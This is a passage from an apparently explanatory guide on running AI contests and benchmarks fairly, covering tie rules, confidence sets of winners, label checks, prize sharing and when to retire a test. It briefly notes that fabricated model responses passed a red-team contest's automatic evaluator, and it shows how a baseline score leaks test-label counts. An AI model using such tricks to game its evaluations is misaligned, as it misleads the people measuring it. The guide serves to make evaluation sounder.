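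Organisers need a tie rule even for exact ties. Zindi gives the higher place to the earlier submission. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, first compares the share of attempts that succeeded, then the time of the last success. Both rules are easy to apply and leave little to argue about, but upload time is unrelated to quality, and a success-rate rule penalises people who experiment.

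### While the contest runs

During the contest, organisers should cap each team's total submissions and show only its rounded best score so far, which keeps the practical part of the Ladder. SAFE limited daily submissions, but each team could still make 270 runs over the contest. SAFE was better protected by having teams upload programs without seeing the test videos, so nobody could label the videos by hand.

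In ChildSafeAds, one team set three labels by hand. Its entry came second with 0.726, but the system alone scored 0.654, which would have placed it sixth. Another team used one leaderboard score to choose between two variants and got 0.702, against 0.680 for its primary system. Both teams disclosed this. Organisers should say at launch whether they allow each practice.

Even a baseline score can reveal information about the test labels. The ChildSafeAds baseline gave every video the most common label, "physical goods". If k of the 503 test videos have that label, its F1 is 2k/(k + 503), and the F1 of each other label is zero. The published average over five labels was 0.1274, so the F1 for physical goods was 0.637, which gives k = 235, the true count. The score also suggests that the rare label was present in the test set. If the average covered only four labels, k would be 172, far below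 what participants would expect from the training data.

Rules fixed in advance sometimes prove faulty. Four days after the African challenge opened, the organisers' representative, meganomaly (2026), announced stricter checks and a rescoring of all submissions in *Scoring Update*, and then raised the submission limit. Participants had been submitting written records of their attacks, and one reported that invented model responses had passed the automatic evaluator. Another proposed that the organisers run every prompt on their own servers. Rescoring everyone was the right remedy, since leaving the fault in place would have been worse.

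Later rule changes are harder to defend. In April, meganomaly (2026) promised in *Feedback on Final Evaluation* that people would do the final evaluation and consider each participant's two best submissions. In May, *Final Scores Are Live* (meganomaly, 2026) described scoring by language models, with one submission per participant, and mentioned no human graders. It gave weights of 55% for quality, 20% for diversity, 15% for reproducibility and 10% for effort, whereas the rules page had listed six criteria without weights. A safe policy is to change a rule during a contest only to fix a fault, and to publish the reason and the date.

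### After the deadline

Once entries close, organisers can work in this order:

1. Freeze every entry and record the versions of the software and the judge.
2. Score each final entry once, on examples that no team has had feedback on.
3. Rerun systems with random outputs a fixed number of times and average the scores.
4. Compute a provisional confidence set of winners.
5. Ask people to check the labels on which those teams disagree, and correct the scores of all teams.
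6. Recompute the set, then apply the prize rule.

Zindi asks participants to fix the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, and may lower a team's rank if its code does not reproduce its score. Fixing the seed makes results reproducible, but it also lets a team try many seeds and keep the luckiest. In ChildSafeAds, one team found that changing the seed moved its score as much as its best modelling ideas did. If the organisers rerun the code with, say, five new seeds of their own, that advantage disappears. Five runs take five times the computing power, so organisers may want to limit them to teams near a prize.

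Contests that rerun attacks on language models also need to publish their settings. One participant in the African challenge asked which software version, numerical precision and temperature the organisers would use, because an attack that works under one set-up can fail under another.

Step 4 is still necessary with a large test set. SAFE's winner led by 0.01 in balanced accuracy on 1,064 real videos and about 1,300 generated ones. Each score has a standard error of about 0.007, so if the two programs' errors are independent, the lead is about one standard error of the difference between their scores.

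Label checks matter most when a model wrote the labels. In ChildSafeAds, GPT-5.4 labelled the videos after the organisers had reviewed samples and revised its instructions. A second model assigned exactly the same legal-risk flags as GPT-5.4 to only 44.4% of the development videos. If two teams disagree on a text and its label turns out to be wrong, correcting it gives one team a correct answer and takes one from the other, so a single correction can reverse a one-example lead. Checking only the texts on which tied teams disagree leaves other label errors in place, but those errors affect every tied team's accuracy equally.

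### A prize decision on 100 examples

Suppose the organisers choose five finalists from the public leaderboard and test them on 100 private texts. The finalists score 0.83, 0.82, 0.82, 0.81 and 0.76. The prizes are $2,000, $1,300, $800, $500 and $400, as in the African challenge. The organisers announced a margin of 0.05 before launch.

| Team | Correct | Only A right, only rival right | One-sided p against A |
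|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83 | – | – |
| B | 82 | 5, 4 | 0.50 |
| C | 82 | 6, 5 | 0.50 |
| D | 81 | 6, 4 | 0.38 |
| E | 76 | 10, 3 | 0.046 |

With four rivals per team, a team leaves the confidence set of winners if any rival beats it with a p-value of at most 0.0125. All five teams stay in the set, even E, which would have dropped out only if A had been right on every text that E got right, plus seven more (p = 0.008).

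This does not make the five teams equally likely to be the best. A rough calculation that treats all true scores as equally plausible beforehand gives A about a 40% chance, B and C a little over 20% each, D about 12% and E less than 1%. The announced margin therefore determines which teams tie for prizes. A, B, C and D are within 0.05 of the top score and count as tied. E is further behind and does not, but the organisers should not claim that the test proved it worse.

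| Team | One winner per place | Shared prizes | Tie-break on fresh texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,000 | $1,150 | $500 to $2,000 |
| B | $1,300 or $800 | $1,150 | $500 to $2,000 |
| C | $800 or $1,300 | $1,150 | $500 to $2,000 |
| D | $500 | $1,150 | $500 to $2,000 |
| E | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Extra labelling cost | None | None | About $280 to $370 for 1,000 texts |

Paying strictly by score is easy to explain and gives teams a reason to look for every improvement, and a single winner attracts sponsors and press coverage. But one text is worth $700 to A, and upload time decides which of B and C gets $500 more. If the whole $5,000 went to first place, one text would decide all of it, and teams would have good reason to spend the last days hunting for lucky variants. The sponsor usually loses little if the wrong one of several close teams wins.

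Sharing pools the $4,600 for the first four places and divides it equally, so one more correct answer earns nothing extra within the tied group. That discourages tuning to noise but weakens the reward for a real improvement of a point or two. A team that copies a leading method would get as much as the team that invented it, and someone who entered under several names could collect several shares, so the rules need to limit each group to one share. Sharing also still leaves a large drop in prize money at the edge of the tied group. A team one text below the margin would lose $750, slightly more than the gap between first and second place under the ordinary rule. Organisers can still announce A as the highest scorer, which gives the press a name without awarding A extra money.

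A tie-break on new texts is the only option that adds evidence. Organisers can again save money by labelling only the texts on which the tied teams disagree. If each pair disagrees on 10% of texts, the four teams will split on 15% to 20% of them, because a three-to-one split puts three of the six pairs in disagreement and a two-to-two split puts four. For 1,000 texts, organisers would need 150 to 200 labels, which would cost $276 to $368 at the $1.84 per item that Souly and colleagues paid.

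If two teams' true scores are one point apart, a test of that size puts the better team ahead about 84% of the time. An 80% chance of a statistically significant result would require about 7,800 texts, which would cost $2,200 to $2,900 to label, around half the prize fund. It seems sensible to hold one tie-break of affordable size and share the prizes among any teams that are still tied.

Organisers can hold a tie-break only if they can run the finalists' systems. If someone has to write each new example by hand, sharing the prize is better. The new texts must come from the same sources as the old ones, or the tie-break will measure a different skill. A tie-break makes finalists wait longer for their money, although checks cause delays anyway. The African challenge published its final scores on May 29, 2026, 40 days after entries closed.

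### Current practice and official guidance

Benchmarks rarely involve prizes, but they influence which models people use, and most benchmark papers compare scores without accounting for noise. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. They found that 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review does not cover later papers or benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so current practice may differ. Two reviewers coding the same paper agreed moderately well (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though an error bar is easier to spot than most of what they had to judge.

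In their checklist, Bean and colleagues ask benchmark creators to report the sample size, justify its statistical power and give uncertainty estimates for all main scores. They accept that not every benchmark can meet every item, and suggest explaining each omission in an appendix.

The US standards agency NIST has drafted voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers quote its advice to consider reporting "both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and support its suggestion to release transcripts. They object that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and use five per task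 themselves. In a companion NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use statistical models to estimate each item's difficulty and how much each source of variation contributes to a score.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the UK's AI Security Institute, the United States and the European Union. AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces the network's first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026). The guidance recommends using power analysis to assess the number of test items, weighing the number of items and runs against the budget, and checking automatic grading against human judgements on a representative sample. It excludes tests of safeguards, measures of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation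 of results. Refusal and jailbreak leaderboards therefore fall outside its scope, although its advice on test size applies equally well to them.

### A checklist for benchmark maintainers

A benchmark has no closing date, so its maintainers need rules that still work as models and examples change:

- Publish each system's result on every example, so that others can run paired tests.
- Show a 95% interval for each score and give tied systems a range of places.
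- Put a version number on the examples, labels, prompts and judge, and never mix versions in one ranking.
- Keep some examples hidden, or replace them regularly.
- State in advance what would make you retire the test.

Per-example results can expose harmful text or help developers recover hidden labels. Maintainers can publish only whether each answer was right, with example numbers shuffled, and release the rest when they retire that version. They can't run a new version on an old model that is no longer available, but if they saved its outputs, they can still rescore them after correcting a label or replacing a judge.

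Here is what a short results table could look like for the five finalists and an invented baseline:

| Possible places | System | Correct | 95% interval | Lead over baseline (95% paired interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | A | 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.89 | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.31) |
| 1 to 5 | B | 0.82 | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.21 (0.11 to 0.31) |
| 1 to 5 | C | 0.82 | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.21 (0.12 to 0.30) |
| 1 to 5 | D | 0.81 | 0.72 to 0.87 | 0.20 (0.10 to 0.30) |
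| 1 to 5 | E | 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.25) |
| – | Baseline | 0.61 | 0.51 to 0.70 | – |

*Version 1.2, 100 texts, one run per system. A shared range of places means that this test could not separate the systems.*

Tied ranks can hide real progress, as their critics worry. If each new model is truly two points better than the last, neighbouring models may always look tied, even though the fifth is eight points better than the first. The last column compares every system with the same fixed baseline, so steady progress remains visible. Developers will still advertise the highest raw score, but readers can see that the order within a tied group means little.

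### Hidden examples and outside checks

Keeping test examples hidden prevents developers from training on them. In July 2026, NIST launched an evaluation programme called AITE on this principle (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It scores models on blind test data and will start with models that handle both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

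However, outsiders can't find mistakes in examples they can't see. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how OpenAI audited the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, and found that about 30% of its tasks were broken. If the tasks had been fully secret, those faults might have gone unnoticed. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that covers manual reviews, removed items, leakage checks and remaining uncertainty. He notes that OpenAI published its finding without the labels for individual tasks.

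Maintainers can keep the test set hidden and still allow some outside scrutiny by giving it to an independent reviewer and publishing a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They can release old examples as new ones replace them. The new examples may be easier or harder, so maintainers should run several older systems on both the old and new sets before comparing scores across versions.

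### When to retire a test

The clearest reason to retire a ranking is that scores are close to the maximum. Once two systems each get at least 95 of 100 examples right, their scores can differ by at most five examples, which is too few to be statistically significant. By this criterion, SimpleSafetyTests could not rank its best models even when it was new, though it can still serve as a pass-or-fail check.

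Maintainers should also suspend a ranking if an audit finds enough faulty examples that correcting them could change the order of the leading systems. They should do the same if systems score clearly lower on newly written examples of the same kind and difficulty, which suggests that the old ones have leaked into training data.

Retiring a test breaks the record of progress, but running the old and new tests together for a while preserves a link between them. A developer may also want to abandon a test on which its models do badly, which is harder if the criteria for retirement are set in advance. The replacement needs its own audit before anyone relies on it. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation five months later because of the broken tasks.
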